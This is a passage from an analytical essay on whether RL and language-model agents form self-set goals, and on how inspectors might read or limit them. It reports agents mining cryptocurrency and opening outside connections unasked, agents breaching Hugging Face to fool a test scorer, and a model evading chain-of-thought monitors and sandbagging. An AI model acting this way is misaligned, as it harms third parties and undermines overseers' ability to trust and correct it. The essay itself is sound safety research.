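Patience makes the problem worse. At a discount of 0.999, the final reward would have to exceed 100. If the agent maximised its average reward, as the later steps of the Alberta Plan intend, no final reward would be large enough, because one payment adds nothing to the average of an endless life. But a task such as tidying pays continually, so an agent of that kind would compare rates. Here are some invented rates for the household robot, where β is the weight on novelty:

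| How the robot spends its time | Tidy rooms, on average | Novelty per minute | Total with β = 1 | Total with β = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly tidying | 3.8 | 0.1 | 3.9 | 4.0 |
| Mostly exploring | 2.5 | 1.0 | 3.5 | 4.5 |

Doubling the weight turns a tidy robot into an explorer.

Something like this happened in the experiment with boxes. Under some of the reward functions that Singh and colleagues tried, agents kept both boxes open more often than under the best one, but they didn't take the time to eat. The television in the maze had a similar but weaker effect, since some agents still learned to reach the goal.

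The same calculation applies to rewards that are closer to control. *Goal Hijacking* gives the example of a bonus for staying active. If finishing the task means shutting down, an agent that earns 0.1 a step for staying on has the same reason not to finish. Empowerment is a stronger case, since a robot that looks two steps ahead on an open floor earns 3.70 bits on every step. At a discount factor of 0.99, even a small weight on empowerment, anything above about 0.0027, would make it outweigh a final reward of 1 for finishing the task.

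### Whether novelty runs out

Curiosity might limit itself, because things stop being new. *Goal Hijacking* recommends a novelty bonus that falls with the number of visits to a state, so that the total is finite. The usual bonuses, 1/*n* and 1/√*n* on the *n*th visit, don't meet that condition unless the agent discounts the future. With 1/*n*, the total from one state is about 7.5 after a thousand visits and keeps growing without limit. With 1/√*n*, it grows faster. A bonus of 1/*n*² would work, since its total never exceeds 1.65 per state.

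The rate at which the bonus falls matters more than the total. In the example with a final reward of 1 and a discount of 0.99, the agent should finish once it can earn no more than about 0.01 a step from novelty. If it visits all states equally often, it reaches that point after roughly this many steps:

| States in the world | Bonus of 1/*n* | Bonus of 1/√*n* |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10 thousand | 1 million |
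| 1 million | 100 million | 10 billion |

The agent may never reach that point in a world with more states than it could visit in its lifetime. A family home is such a world if every arrangement of toys and people counts as a different state.

How long novelty lasts depends on what the agent treats as familiar. If a robot's features are coarse, different rainy afternoons may all look the same to it, and novelty runs out early even in a huge world. If its memory is small, things it has forgotten may seem new again. The bird in the corridors had only nine squares, but its bonus depended on how recently it had taken an action, so old actions became novel again. A bird that cycled through 40 different actions would earn 0.975 a step, before weighting, for as long as it lived. Even a reward for learning progress might not run out if the agent kept forgetting things and relearning them.

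In OaK, the outcome would depend on whether the designer made novelty part of the main reward or only the target of a subtask. If it is part of the main reward, planning and pruning both favour it. If it is only a subtask's target, which Sutton and colleagues' formula for general value functions allows, planning and pruning give it no weight, though a practice rule could still give that subtask some of the agent's time.

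Researchers could put the same novelty formula in each of these places and compare the agents in worlds of 100, 10,000 and a million states. If the planner and pruning work as intended, agents with a subtask that rewards novelty should spend about the same share of their time on the main task regardless of world size, while agents with novelty in the main reward should spend less as the world grows. If the agents with the subtask also neglected the main task more in larger worlds, researchers could first try switching off the practice rule.

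## Whether trained agents have sought resources or access unasked

The second dispute is whether trained agents have sought money, computing power or access without being asked, even if only as a means to another goal.

Most of the evidence comes from language models that developers trained further with reinforcement learning, often with tools such as one for running code, and none of these models is an OaK agent. A language model is first trained on an enormous amount of human writing, including stories about machines that resist being switched off and advice on making money with computers. It may produce a plan for getting resources because its training text contains similar plans, whether or not the resources would help with its task. An OaK agent would start without that training and would have to discover such a plan through its own model of the world.

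Findings from language models about which means are useful are the most likely to apply to other agents. If extra access helps a language model finish a job, it would probably help any other agent that had the same job and could get that access. Findings about restraint apply less well, since a language model may leave other people's property alone because of norms it learned from human writing.

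In each case, it matters whether the prompt or task suggested the behaviour, whether the behaviour was a means of completing the task, and how often it happened.

### Two agents in a maze

One controlled test of the convergence argument involved no language model. Harris and simonsdsuo (2022), in *Instrumental convergence*, put two simulated agents in a 31-square maze. One agent stood for a person and learned to collect reward as if it were alone. They then froze its behaviour while the other agent, which stood for a powerful AI, learned the best response to it. They repeated this for many pairs of randomly drawn rewards, with each agent's reward unrelated to the other's.

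The researchers used a two-agent version of Turner and colleagues' measure to calculate each agent's power for every arrangement of the two agents in the maze, and then calculated the correlation between the two agents' power. A correlation of 0 would mean that one agent's power had no overall tendency to rise or fall with the other's, and −1 would mean that arrangements giving one agent more power always gave the other proportionally less.

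| How far the agents look ahead | Agents can share a square | Agents can't share a square |
|---|---|---|
| A very short way (discount 0.1) | −0.54 | −0.45 |
| A long way (discount 0.99) | −0.32 | −0.45 |

The correlation was negative in all four versions, although the agents' goals were unrelated. When the agents couldn't share a square, short-sighted agents had a common interest in keeping apart, which reduced the conflict. But the far-sighted AI had the most power when it was two steps away from being able to trap the person in a dead-end corridor. Only a patient AI can profit from a blockade that takes several moves to set up, and Harris and simonsdsuo noticed signs of this only at discount factors above about 0.9, where the signs appeared fairly abruptly.

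Nobody suggested blocking the corridor, and the AI received no special reward for it, so this is a clear example of an AI taking control as a means to another end. The study doesn't show how often an AI with a particular reward would block the corridor, because power is an average over many rewards.

Part of the conflict also comes from how the researchers set up the rewards. Each agent's reward depended on where both agents were, so an AI might do best when the person was in one particular square, and their interests could clash even when they could walk through each other. If a household robot were rewarded only for tidy rooms, its reward would depend less on where people stand. The simulated person also never adapted to the AI, whereas a real person would soon learn to stay out of the corridor.

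### Answers about shutdown and copying

Researchers can also ask language models what they would do. In 2025, He and colleagues built a benchmark, InstrumentalEval, to compare instrumental goals in language models trained with different kinds of reinforcement learning. Its 76 tasks test whether the models reason about evading shutdown, hacking computers, running copies of themselves, hiding unwanted behaviour, pretending to be aligned, and deceiving people. Another language model judges each answer.

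Finished models differ in many ways besides their reinforcement learning, so it is hard to tell what caused a difference between them. In *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR*, Alparslan, Tanwisuth and Petterson (2026) tested a single model, OLMo-3-7B-Think, at 16 points in its training. The model learned first from example answers, then from comparisons between better and worse answers, and finally by reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a program can check, such as mathematics and coding problems.

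| Point in training | Instrumental answers out of 76 | Share |
|---|---|---|
| After learning from examples | 19 | 25.0% |
| After learning from comparisons | 29 | 38.2% |
| Reinforcement learning, step 200 | 35 | 46.1% |
| Reinforcement learning, step 600 | 24 | 31.6% |
| Reinforcement learning, step 1,375 | 13 | 17.1% |
| Finished model | 9 | 11.8% |

Alparslan and colleagues conclude that instrumental answers became more common early in reinforcement learning and then fell below their original level. The early rise is doubtful, because ten of the 16 additional answers had appeared before reinforcement learning began. The peak of 35 at step 200 may also be partly luck, since the five measurements between the start of reinforcement learning and that step, and the next one after it, were all between 26 and 31.

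The fall is better supported. Between the first stage and the finished model, the answer changed from instrumental to harmless on 13 tasks and the other way on only 3. If both kinds of change were equally likely, a split at least this uneven would occur about 2 per cent of the time. In preliminary results for a larger version of the model, the share also fell, from 35.5 to 22.4 per cent.

The exact percentages depend heavily on the judge. A second judge agreed with the first on 69 per cent of answers on average, and on only 55 per cent at step 200. Agreement reached 88 per cent for the finished model, but this is weak evidence that the judges agreed about which answers were harmful. The first judge had found 67 of the 76 answers harmless, so a second judge that called every answer harmless would have agreed with it exactly as often.

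The tasks bring up shutdown, copying or deception, so these answers weren't fully unprompted. Alparslan and colleagues classified 41 of the 76 prompts as having a harmful framing. They found that harmful framing and two other features of the framing explained about 15 per cent of the variation in scores, and that correcting for harmful framing left the overall fall unchanged. The wording therefore doesn't seem to explain the fall, but it may well have affected the number of instrumental answers at each stage.

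The results count against the prediction that more reinforcement learning always makes a model more inclined to seek power, but they are weaker evidence about agents that use real tools on long tasks. Acquiring computers doesn't increase a model's reward when that reward depends on the answer to a maths problem, so this training did little to encourage it. Alparslan and colleagues suggest that broader kinds of reinforcement learning might create more pressure to seek power, and they caution that an instrumental answer doesn't show that the model has the corresponding goal.

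### Agents that choose their own tasks

Another way to look for unprompted goals is to give an agent no task. Szeider (2025), in *What Do LLM Agents Do When Left Alone?*, did this with six language models from Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI and Google. He ran each model three times, for ten cycles per run. The agent ended each cycle by writing a note to itself, which it received at the start of the next.

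In seven runs, the agent carried out a project. One agent invented an algorithm inspired by ants, wrote a program to test it, and looked for bugs, although it could not run the program. In four runs, the agent experimented on itself. One of these agents predicted that it would start its next cycle by writing to the human operator, but it read its notes instead and treated the failed prediction as an exciting discovery. In the remaining seven runs, the agent philosophised about its own nature. The choice depended strongly on the model. Both OpenAI models carried out projects in all their runs, while Claude Opus 4.1 always philosophised.

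None of the three patterns involves seeking resources, but the agents had very little opportunity to do so. They could only store notes and send messages to the operator. Szeider also described the agent in its prompt as "designed for continuous exploration" and instructed it to choose what to explore, which probably encouraged intellectual projects.

Eighteen runs are also too few to rule out a rare behaviour. If an agent sought resources in 15 per cent of runs, there would still be about a 5 per cent chance of seeing no examples in 18 independent runs. A more informative version would give the agents a small budget and the option to buy more computing time, without suggesting that they use either. Agents that bought computing time only when a project needed it would be using it as a means, while continuing to buy it when they had no project would look more like a drive.

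Szeider's agents chose their tasks after training, whereas the language model in *Absolute Zero* (2025) set its own problems during training. It invented programming puzzles and then solved them. For example, it might write a program and then work out what input would produce a given output. A computer ran the programs to check the answers, and the model earned rewards both for setting puzzles and for solving them.

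Most of the models in the study were versions of Qwen, but one based on Llama-3.1-8B wrote in its reasoning that its aim was to "outsmart all these groups of intelligent machines and less intelligent humans". The researchers called this an "uh-oh moment" and reported several instances of concerning reasoning from this model, but they didn't say how many puzzles it had worked on.

The aim in this sentence may have come from the model's task, although it sounds like an ambition to gain the upper hand over people. The model's job included inventing puzzles, and anyone who sets a difficult puzzle is trying to outsmart the people who attempt it. On that reading, the aim would end with the task. The researchers reported worrying reasoning but no attempt to obtain anything. Their system also rejected programs that used certain sensitive software packages, so the model had little scope to act on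 such an ambition.

*Absolute Zero* is also a limited test of self-set goals, because the researchers fixed the types of puzzle and the way of checking answers. In a separate comparison using a Qwen model, training the puzzle-setter as well as the solver raised the average score from 45.4 to 46.8, so learning which problems to set made little difference. An agent that had to learn which skills it needed for a whole life in a household would gain more from choosing its goals well.

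### Cryptocurrency mining during training

The clearest reported case of an agent taking resources unasked arose by accident rather than in a study like these. A research team affiliated with the Chinese company Alibaba was developing ROME, a language-model agent for programming and other practical tasks. According to the team's technical report, *Let It Flow* (2025), early one morning the company's firewall issued a burst of security alerts about the team's training servers. The team first suspected a configuration error or an outside attacker.

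The alerts kept recurring, so the researchers compared their timing with records of the agent's activity. They found that the suspicious traffic consistently coincided with episodes in which the agent was using tools and running code, and that the agent had started the actions itself. It had used the team's graphics processors to mine cryptocurrency (earn digital money by performing computations). In another incident, it had opened a remote-access connection to an outside computer.

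The report states that no prompt asked for mining or outside access and that the tasks didn't require them. The behaviour recurred irregularly over several runs. The researchers don't say how many episodes there were or how many were affected, so nobody can calculate a rate.

Why the agent did this is less clear. The researchers call the actions "instrumental side effects", which could mean steps towards completing the task or by-products of using tools. Perhaps the agent wrongly expected money and access to be useful. It may instead have reproduced something from its training text, since instructions for mining cryptocurrency are easy to find online. Or it may have come to want money or computing power for its own sake, but the account quotes none of the agent's reasoning, so there is no direct evidence for this.

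If the agent had spent any money it earned on something that helped with its task, that would be good evidence that it was mining as a means of completing the task. The account leaves out who would have received the money and whether the agent tried to use it.

The researchers attribute the behaviour to reinforcement learning, but a model other than ROME may have produced it. They describe the behaviour in their section on preparing training data, and they generated some of that data with other models, including Claude. If another model produced these episodes, we could learn little from them about the effect of ROME's own training.

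The agent described in Axios' *This AI agent freed itself and started secretly mining crypto* (2026) acted outside the limits the team had intended. The title suggests something more dramatic, but the technical report doesn't describe the agent copying itself to another computer or trying to avoid being switched off.

The team could learn more by rerunning the affected episodes many times from just before the mining began. In some reruns, they could give the agent spare computing power and tell it that more was available on request. If it mined less often in those reruns, it had probably been trying to meet a perceived need. If it continued even after finishing its task, habit or a drive would be a better explanation, and blocking its usual method would help show which.

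### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. According to The Decoder, OpenAI first reported that the agents did this to steal solutions to the test. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, then investigated at OpenAI with a contractor from Redwood Research. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) concluded that the agents were mainly trying to understand how the test's automatic scorer worked.

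Each agent had to break into a piece of software through a specified weakness and retrieve hidden data as proof. Some of the tasks were impossible by mistake, and most of the agents that started looking for ways to cheat had been given one of these. The agents were supposed to be isolated from one another, but some discovered that others were working at the same time and set up a shared message board.

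In less than four hours, the agents found a general way to produce the hidden data without completing the task, according to one of the investigators, Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. But they believed the scorer would check how they had obtained the data and disqualify them for cheating. They spent the following days looking for a way to deceive the scorer or change the records it would read, which led to the attack on Hugging Face. As far as METR could tell, OpenAI had never put such a check in place, so the agents could have passed with the data they already had.

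Stealing answers would have gained the agents little by then, which supports METR's account of their aim. They sought access to Hugging Face, help from other agents and control over their own records, all of which served the aim of getting a passing score.

The task partly prompted the behaviour, because OpenAI had asked the agents to break into software and they were already looking for weaknesses. OpenAI hadn't asked them to attack another company, and METR found that agents joined the attack even though they recognised that it was outside their assigned tasks. The case shows agents going well beyond their instructions, but it is weaker evidence about whether an agent given ordinary office work would start hacking.

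It also provides only limited support for the thesis that very different final goals lead to the same means. The agents had different software to break into, but all were trying to pass the same test. A better experiment would give agents unrelated tasks, such as writing a report and planning a journey, and check whether they sought the same kinds of access.

The share of agents that joined the attack depends on which agents one counts. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents. About 1,200 of them used the message board, and about 700 of those joined the attack. That is about 58 per cent of the agents on the message board but, if OpenAI launched at least 20,000, no more than 3.5 per cent of all agents.

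The agents read one another's messages and divided up the work, so these weren't 700 independent decisions. One agent became a coordinator and, while it was active, sent about a tenth of all assignments. Agents that received assignments often passed parts of them on to others. METR examined 30 randomly chosen agents, and 9 had received work traceable to the coordinator. The 700 is therefore a poor guide to how often an agent would behave this way on its own. The case also shows that a plan conceived by a few agents can spread to hundreds once they can communicate.

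Some agents risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the others. Some of these agents believed they had already seen data that would disqualify them, so they had little to lose even if they cared only about their own scores. Their helpfulness could also be a habit from training, or a sign that they had taken on the group's success as a goal.

METR's investigators had more than 70,000 messages and files and about 1,300 very long records of individual agents to review, so they relied heavily on AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable. OpenAI set the scope of the investigation and could remove non-public information from the report, although METR says the removals weren't important to its conclusions except where noted.

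The Decoder reported that METR had already documented dozens of other incidents across all the major AI companies. These make it less likely that the Hugging Face attack was an isolated accident, but we can't calculate how often such incidents happen without also knowing how many times agents behaved as intended. METR wants companies to keep systematic records and to have the most serious cases investigated to determine the agents' "motives" and how training and deployment produced them.

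An OaK agent rewarded for a passing score could have a similar reason to interfere with a scorer. On an impossible task, the agent could pass only by deceiving the scorer, so it could keep a self-set subtask such as "find out how the scorer works" when it prunes its subtasks.

It is still unknown whether the OpenAI agents would have stopped once they had reached their goal. Activity on the message board dropped sharply towards the end of 13 July, but many agents' runs had already ended by then, so the drop doesn't show that the agents stopped because they had reached it. Researchers could recreate the situation in a closed simulation and tell some of the agents, truthfully, that they had passed. If those agents stopped trying to get into the simulated outside company, their search for access was a means to passing. If they kept trying, that would be the first good evidence from this case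 of something closer to a drive.

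## Whether an agent's self-set goals can be read

It is hard to tell from their behavior alone whether the OpenAI agents sought access only to pass their test. It would be easier if investigators could read an agent's goals from its internals. An OaK agent should be a good candidate for this because the design requires it to store each subtask as a separate item.

### What OaK's list would show

For every subtask, the agent has to keep the feature it is trying to raise, the size of the bonus, the option it has learned, the option's predicted outcome, and some score for how useful the option has been. Anyone with access to the agent's memory could print all of this. Here is an imagined entry for the household robot:

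| Item | Entry for one subtask |
|---|---|
| Feature | Unit 48,213, a combination of units 9,077 and 31,560 |
| Bonus weight | 9 (the feature's present weight is 2) |
| Option | Policy and stopping rule number 611 |
| Predicted outcome | Ends after 40 seconds with unit 48,213 at 0.9, and collects 1.3 in reward on the way |
| Usefulness | Best choice in 3 per cent of the planner's comparisons this week |

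An inspector could tell from this that the feature used to be worth more than it is now, because the bonus is well above the present weight. The inspector could also see that the robot gives up almost nothing by using the option, since 40 seconds of ordinary tidying at 2 a minute would earn about 1.3 as well, and that the planner sometimes ranks the option above all others.

But the inspector can't tell from the entry what unit 48,213 stands for. If the inspector looks up the 100 moments when the unit was highest, they might find that the kitchen door was open in all of them and the kitchen was empty in 96, because the family usually leaves the door open when they go out. The unit might stand for an open door or for an empty kitchen. The printed entry could look the same for both subtasks, but a robot with the first would practise turning handles, while a robot with the second might practise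 getting people to leave.

Some features may have no plain meaning. Sutton and colleagues want new features to draw on older signals as well as existing features, so a feature can depend on earlier events. If each feature combines two others, a feature five generations removed from the robot's sensors can depend on 32 original signals, and one ten generations removed can depend on 1,024. Javed's comparison with the private vocabulary of elite athletes applies here, although an inspector can't ask the agent what a feature means, as they could ask an athlete about a word.

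Labels would also go out of date. If the robot replaced a random 1 per cent of its features every day, only about 55 per cent of the features an inspector had labelled would remain after 60 days. Ordinary learning could also change what the surviving features represent, making their labels wrong.

The option keyboard lets the agent combine subtasks into chords, which also makes its goals harder to read. The agent's model predicts where each chord leads but treats the chord itself as a "non-interpreted name". An inspector would have to work out a chord's purpose from those predictions, or from the features behind its keys, if the inspector knew what those features meant.

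The list would also leave out some of what drives the robot, such as a habit in the policy that controls the motors or a mistaken belief that stored electricity is valuable in itself. An inspector could find the mistaken belief as a high weight in the main value function if they knew which feature represented stored electricity.

### Reading plans from agents that keep no list

Most trained agents don't store their goals as separate items. *Demystifying the Mechanisms Behind Emergent Exploration in Goal-conditioned RL* (2025) points out that explicit subgoals make an agent easier to understand, but that adding them requires changing the agent's architecture or giving it extra training tasks. The alternative is to look for goals in a network that wasn't designed to show them.

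An early example used a maze-solving network from Langosco and colleagues. In training, the cheese had always been near the top right corner, and afterwards the network sometimes went to that corner instead of the cheese. Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, examined 128 of its channels, each a grid of numbers laid out like a map of the maze. Eleven of them tracked the cheese. Raising a single number in one channel, out of 32,768 at that point in the network, often sent the agent to the corresponding part of the maze. Moving the cheese itself steered the agent better than editing all eleven channels, which suggests that the network also tracked the cheese in ways the researchers hadn't found.

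Later researchers used the puzzle game Sokoban to look for plans as well as destinations. The player must push boxes onto targets and can't pull them, so one careless push can make the puzzle unsolvable. Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, studied an agent that plays on an 8-by-8 board with four boxes. The agent is model-free, meaning its designers gave it no separate model for predicting the results of its actions.

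The researchers used probes, simple classifiers trained to predict a particular fact from a network's internal numbers. They guessed that the agent would plan square by square, so they trained probes to predict two facts about each square: the direction from which the agent would next step onto it, if it ever did, and the direction in which it would next push a box off it. Each probe took 32 numbers per square as input and had only 160 weights, so it could do little planning itself.

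The best probes for box pushes had F1 scores between 0.91 and 0.93 for each of the four directions. A score of 1 would mean that a probe identified every square from which the agent will push a box that way, and no others. A similar probe given the board as input, one square at a time, scored 0.31 for pushes to the right and 0 for the other directions. With the neighbouring squares added, it scored only about 0.4 for pushes up and down. The plan was therefore in the network, and the probe wasn't just computing it from the puzzle. The agent's own steps were harder to read, with scores of about 0.82 in the same layer of the network.

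The readings usually formed connected routes from boxes to targets when drawn on the board. In one level, the agent first planned to push a box down a corridor, which would have cut off its access to another box. After more computation, it switched to a longer route that worked. When the researchers made the agent wait five moves before acting, its plans became more accurate during the wait.

### Changing the plan to see whether it matters

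A probe can pick up information that the network never uses. To rule this out, Bush and colleagues altered the plan and watched what the agent did. They built levels with a short solution and a long one, and tried to make the agent take the long one. For each square they wanted to change, they applied

*g*′ = *g* + *w*

where *g* is the list of 32 numbers for that square and *w* is the list of weights that a probe had learned for the desired reading, such as "the agent will never step here". For comparison, they added random patterns of about the same size. The agent then took the longer route in these percentages of cases:

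| Layer of the network | Agent's route: probe's pattern | Agent's route: random pattern | Box's route: probe's pattern | Box's route: random pattern |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 94.6 | 33.7 | 56.2 | 31.5 |
| Second | 90.1 | 29.8 | 72.7 | 30.9 |
| Third | 98.8 | 27.8 | 80.6 | 4.1 |

The random patterns gave very uneven results, so the comparison is rough. The gap for boxes is not very impressive in the first layer, but it is hard to dismiss in the third. The agent's behaviour depends on the plan that the probes decode.

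Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) studied a similar agent without using probes in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*. They inspected all 96 channels in its memory by hand and found 59 that marked the future paths of the boxes or the agent. Erasing what these channels carried over from earlier steps cut the share of puzzles solved by 57.6 per cent, compared with 10.5 per cent for the other 37 channels. The number of channels doesn't explain the difference, since erasing a random 37 of the path channels still cut the share solved by 41.3 per cent.

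Editing the channels also changed behaviour more reliably than editing with a probe. For the agent's own movements, editing the channels produced the intended action 53.2 per cent of the time, against 20.7 per cent with a probe. Both figures are low partly because these channels matter only when the agent isn't pushing a box. Taufeeque and colleagues conclude that the probes had given weight to channels that merely correlate with the plan. An inspector relying on a probe might therefore predict an agent's behaviour well but fail to change it.

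They also found that the agent's internal standard for a good path differs from its reward. In training, each step reduced the agent's reward by 0.1, so shorter solutions scored higher. The path channels don't represent this penalty. The agent usually takes the shorter route because the network extends possible paths from both ends at a limited speed, and short paths join up first. The researchers exploited this to make the agent take the longer of two routes. They regard the mismatch as harmless, which is true in a puzzle game. But it would be hard to notice from ordinary play, since an agent that counted steps would usually choose the same routes.

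These are the most detailed readings of a trained agent's plans so far, but the conditions were favourable. The researchers already knew that the agent's task was to get boxes onto targets, the grids inside the network line up with the squares of the board, and the networks had finished training. Even so, Taufeeque and colleagues found no meaning for 21 of the 96 channels. A household robot would have far more channels and no board to line them up with, and nobody would have listed its goals beforehand.

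Researchers have begun to probe agents in busier surroundings. *What Probing Reveals about Autonomous Driving* (2026) probes driving agents for the car's own plan and for its predictions about the vehicles around it. Predictions about others would matter to anyone checking a robot for attempts at control, because a plan to keep people out of the kitchen has to include a prediction of what they will do.

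### Goals that last for many steps

The Sokoban probes read single steps and pushes, but an option can last for hundreds of actions. In *Emergent temporal abstractions in autoregressive models enable hierarchical reinforcement learning*, Kobayashi, Schimpf and colleagues (2025) looked for something more like an option in sequence models, which learn to predict the next item in a series, as language models do. They trained the models to predict the movements of agents that visited coloured squares in a particular order. Some agents moved around a grid, and others were simulated four-legged robots. The training data contained no rewards or information about where an agent was heading.

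Probes could still read the current destination from inside the grid model, and they became more certain as the agent got further on its way. At this stage, the probes were reading the model's guess about another agent's goal. To find out whether the same information could direct the model's own actions, the researchers trained a controller for each destination. A controller is a table of numbers *U* that changes the model's internal activity *e*:

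*e* ← *e* + *Ue*

When the right controllers were switched on in the right order, the models solved tasks that were longer than any in their training and that combined the destinations in new orders. On the grid, the agent had to visit 12 coloured squares instead of 6. The controllers worked best in the middle of the network, although probes could read the destination all the way to the last layer. Finding a goal in one part of a network therefore doesn't show that this is the best place to change it.

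Kobayashi and colleagues then trained a second network, the metacontroller, to discover controllers without being given any destinations. At each step, it mixes its previous instruction *z* with a new candidate *z̃*:

*z*_t = β_t *z̃*_t + (1 − β_t) *z*_{t−1}

The old instruction continues when β is near 0, and a new one replaces it when β is near 1. Training did not directly penalise frequent switching, but the metacontroller learned to switch almost exactly when the agent in the data started towards a new destination.

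This produces a series of goals with start and finish times, similar to OaK's list, for a model that has no such list. The goals are again numbers, so a person has to find out which of them means "go to blue". During training, the metacontroller takes the whole recording as input, including later events, so in that form it would suit reviewing past behaviour better than monitoring it live.

The method also worked only because the researchers froze the sequence model first. When both networks learned together, the metacontroller usually switched once at the beginning and never again, and the match with destinations disappeared. That is discouraging for agents like OaK, in which everything keeps learning, although OaK needs such a tool less because its options come with stopping rules that an inspector can look up. Kobayashi and colleagues warn that their tasks were simple and tightly controlled,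 and they have not tried the method on large language models yet.

### Goals stated in words

An agent built on a language model can write down goals such as "learn to open the fridge". An inspector could read hundreds of these in an afternoon without probing the model's internals. But the wording doesn't specify how the agent will decide whether it has succeeded. If a robot checks "tidy the kitchen" from a camera image, it can pass the check by pointing the camera at the one clean shelf.

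An agent may also not do what it writes. One agent in Szeider's study wrongly predicted how it would start its next cycle. That was probably a mistake rather than deception, but it shows that a stated intention is evidence to check against behaviour.

Many language models also write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they act. METR worked out why the OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face largely from what the agents had written to themselves and each other. But such records are incomplete, because the model computes each word through internal activity that the text doesn't have to describe. According to Gizmodo, several OpenAI researchers co-wrote a 2025 paper that called monitoring chains of thought valuable but "fragile".

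Chain-of-thought monitoring has since become less reliable for at least one leading model. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published on 3 September with the release of GPT-6 Astra, reports that Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than that of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra has more control over what it writes in its chain of thought and is less likely to include incriminating information. When OpenAI instructed it to evade monitoring, it could deliberately underperform without being detected, and it sometimes evaded the monitors while carrying out sabotage tasks.

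Forkast, a news site, links the decline to a technique called recurrent depth, which would let the model do more of its processing without writing anything. OpenAI's overview doesn't mention this, so the explanation is uncertain.

Most of the worrying results come from tests in which OpenAI told Astra to hide what it was doing. In OpenAI's other tests, Astra broke safety and security restrictions less often than Sol. It also received about half as many flags as Sol for more serious misbehaviour in a simulation based on more than 54,000 of the company's own coding tasks.

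If the monitor relies on written reasoning, fewer flags could mean less misbehaviour or less detection. Suppose Sol misbehaved 100 times and the monitor caught 80. If Astra received 40 flags, it might have misbehaved 50 times with the same share caught, or 100 times with only 40 per cent caught. OpenAI's other tests make it more likely that Astra really did improve, but the flags alone can't establish this. OpenAI concludes that developers need ways to audit a model beyond reading its chain of thought.

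Researchers are working on such methods for language-model agents. *Beyond the Black Box* (2026) examines an agent's internal activity just before it decides whether to use a tool. It uses a sparse autoencoder, a second network that splits this activity into many features, only a few of which are active at once. These features are often easier to name than the original numbers, and the researchers can remove one to see how the decision changes. A similar network might help interpret unit 48,213, but it would need retraining as the robot's features changed.

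*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) uses a navigation task to read both an agent's internal map of its surroundings and its plan. This helps to distinguish odd goals from mistaken beliefs. A robot that keeps opening the medicine cupboard might seem to want medicine, but if its internal map wrongly shows the cleaning cloths there, it is probably looking for a cloth.

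### What an inspector would have to find out

To understand the imagined entry, an inspector would need to know what the feature means, when the robot uses the option, and what happens if someone removes it.

The best way to test what a unit represents is to record it in situations where the possible explanations predict different values. The inspector could record unit 48,213 while the family eats dinner with the door open, and again when the kitchen is empty and the door is shut. If the unit's value is 0.1 in the first case and 0.9 in the second, it tracks empty kitchens. Other explanations, such as a quiet kitchen, may remain, and each needs its own test.

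To find out when the robot uses the option, the inspector needs a log as well as the list. For each use, the log should record the robot's situation, the reward it predicted for this option and for the next best one, and whether the planner or a practice rule made the choice. Suppose the robot used the option 50 times in a week, 45 of them just before dinner, and predicted a gain each time because an empty kitchen stays tidy. Emptying the kitchen would then be a means to its reward. If the robot kept doing it when it predicted a loss, and no practice rule had taken over, that would suggest a habit or a drive.

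To answer the last question, the inspector could run a copy of the robot with the option disabled. Suppose its reward falls only from 2.0 to 1.9 a minute, but the time the family spends in the kitchen rises from 20 to 90 minutes a day. The rise in kitchen time would show that the option had been keeping the family out of the kitchen, which the inspector could not tell from the reward alone.

If nothing changed, the inspector couldn't conclude that the option was harmless, because another option or a chord might have taken its place. Testing every pair would soon become impractical, since 1,000 options make 499,500 pairs. It would be quicker to find all the options that the model predicts will end with an empty kitchen, then disable them together.

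The copy would also go on learning, so the inspector should check it again later. If it has built a new option for emptying the kitchen, removing the subtask did not remove the underlying cause, which is that the robot still predicts more reward when nobody is in the kitchen. As long as it does, deleting entries from its list will only delay the return of such options.

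## How self-set goals could be limited

Designers can change what the agent gains from its goals, how strong those goals may become, or how far ahead the agent plans, instead of deleting subtasks one by one. Most of these methods come from work on simpler agents, and each still leaves the agent some way to cause harm.

### Bonuses that cancel out

A badly designed bonus can pull an agent away from its task. *Potential-Based Intrinsic Motivation* (Forbes, Villalobos-Arias and colleagues, 2024) describes a bicycle-riding agent from the 1990s that received a bonus for moving towards a goal. It rode in small circles, collecting the bonus on every lap, and never reached the goal.

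In 1999, Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell gave a formula for shaping rewards that an agent can't exploit like this:

*F* = γΦ(*s*′) − Φ(*s*)

Here *s* is the state the agent leaves and *s*′ is the state it enters. Φ, the potential, is a number the designer assigns to each state. The agent gains when it moves to a state with a higher potential and loses when it moves back.

Suppose the hall has a potential of 1, the kitchen door 3 and the kitchen 6. Without discounting (γ = 1), a robot that goes from the hall to the door, into the kitchen and back to the hall receives +2, +3 and −5, which add up to 0. The same happens on any loop, because the potential of each state appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign:

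(Φ(*s*₁) − Φ(*s*₀)) + (Φ(*s*₂) − Φ(*s*₁)) + … + (Φ(*s*₀) − Φ(*s*_{n−1})) = 0

With a discount of 0.9, the three steps give 1.7, 2.4 and −5.1, and their discounted sum is about −0.27 instead of 0. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) therefore rejects the common statement that a loop generates no bonus. However, as long as the potential is bounded, every policy gets the same discounted total from a given starting state. A robot that circles through the kitchen forever gets a discounted total of −1, and so does one that stays in the hall and loses 0.1 on every step. This is why the bonus can't change which policy is best.

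This kind of bonus would also suit an agent that maximises its average reward. Without discounting, the robot can never be more than 5 ahead in this flat. Over 1,000 steps, that averages at most 0.005 a step, and the average approaches zero as the number of steps grows.

The guarantee protects only the task reward. If locking the children in the hall earns the most reward for tidiness, it is still the best policy after the designer adds the bonus.

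### Curiosity that the agent pays back

A curiosity reward doesn't fit the 1999 formula, because it depends on what the agent has seen before as well as where it is now. Forbes and colleagues found a workaround for tasks that end. The agent receives its curiosity rewards as usual, but on the last step it loses their total, adjusted for discounting.

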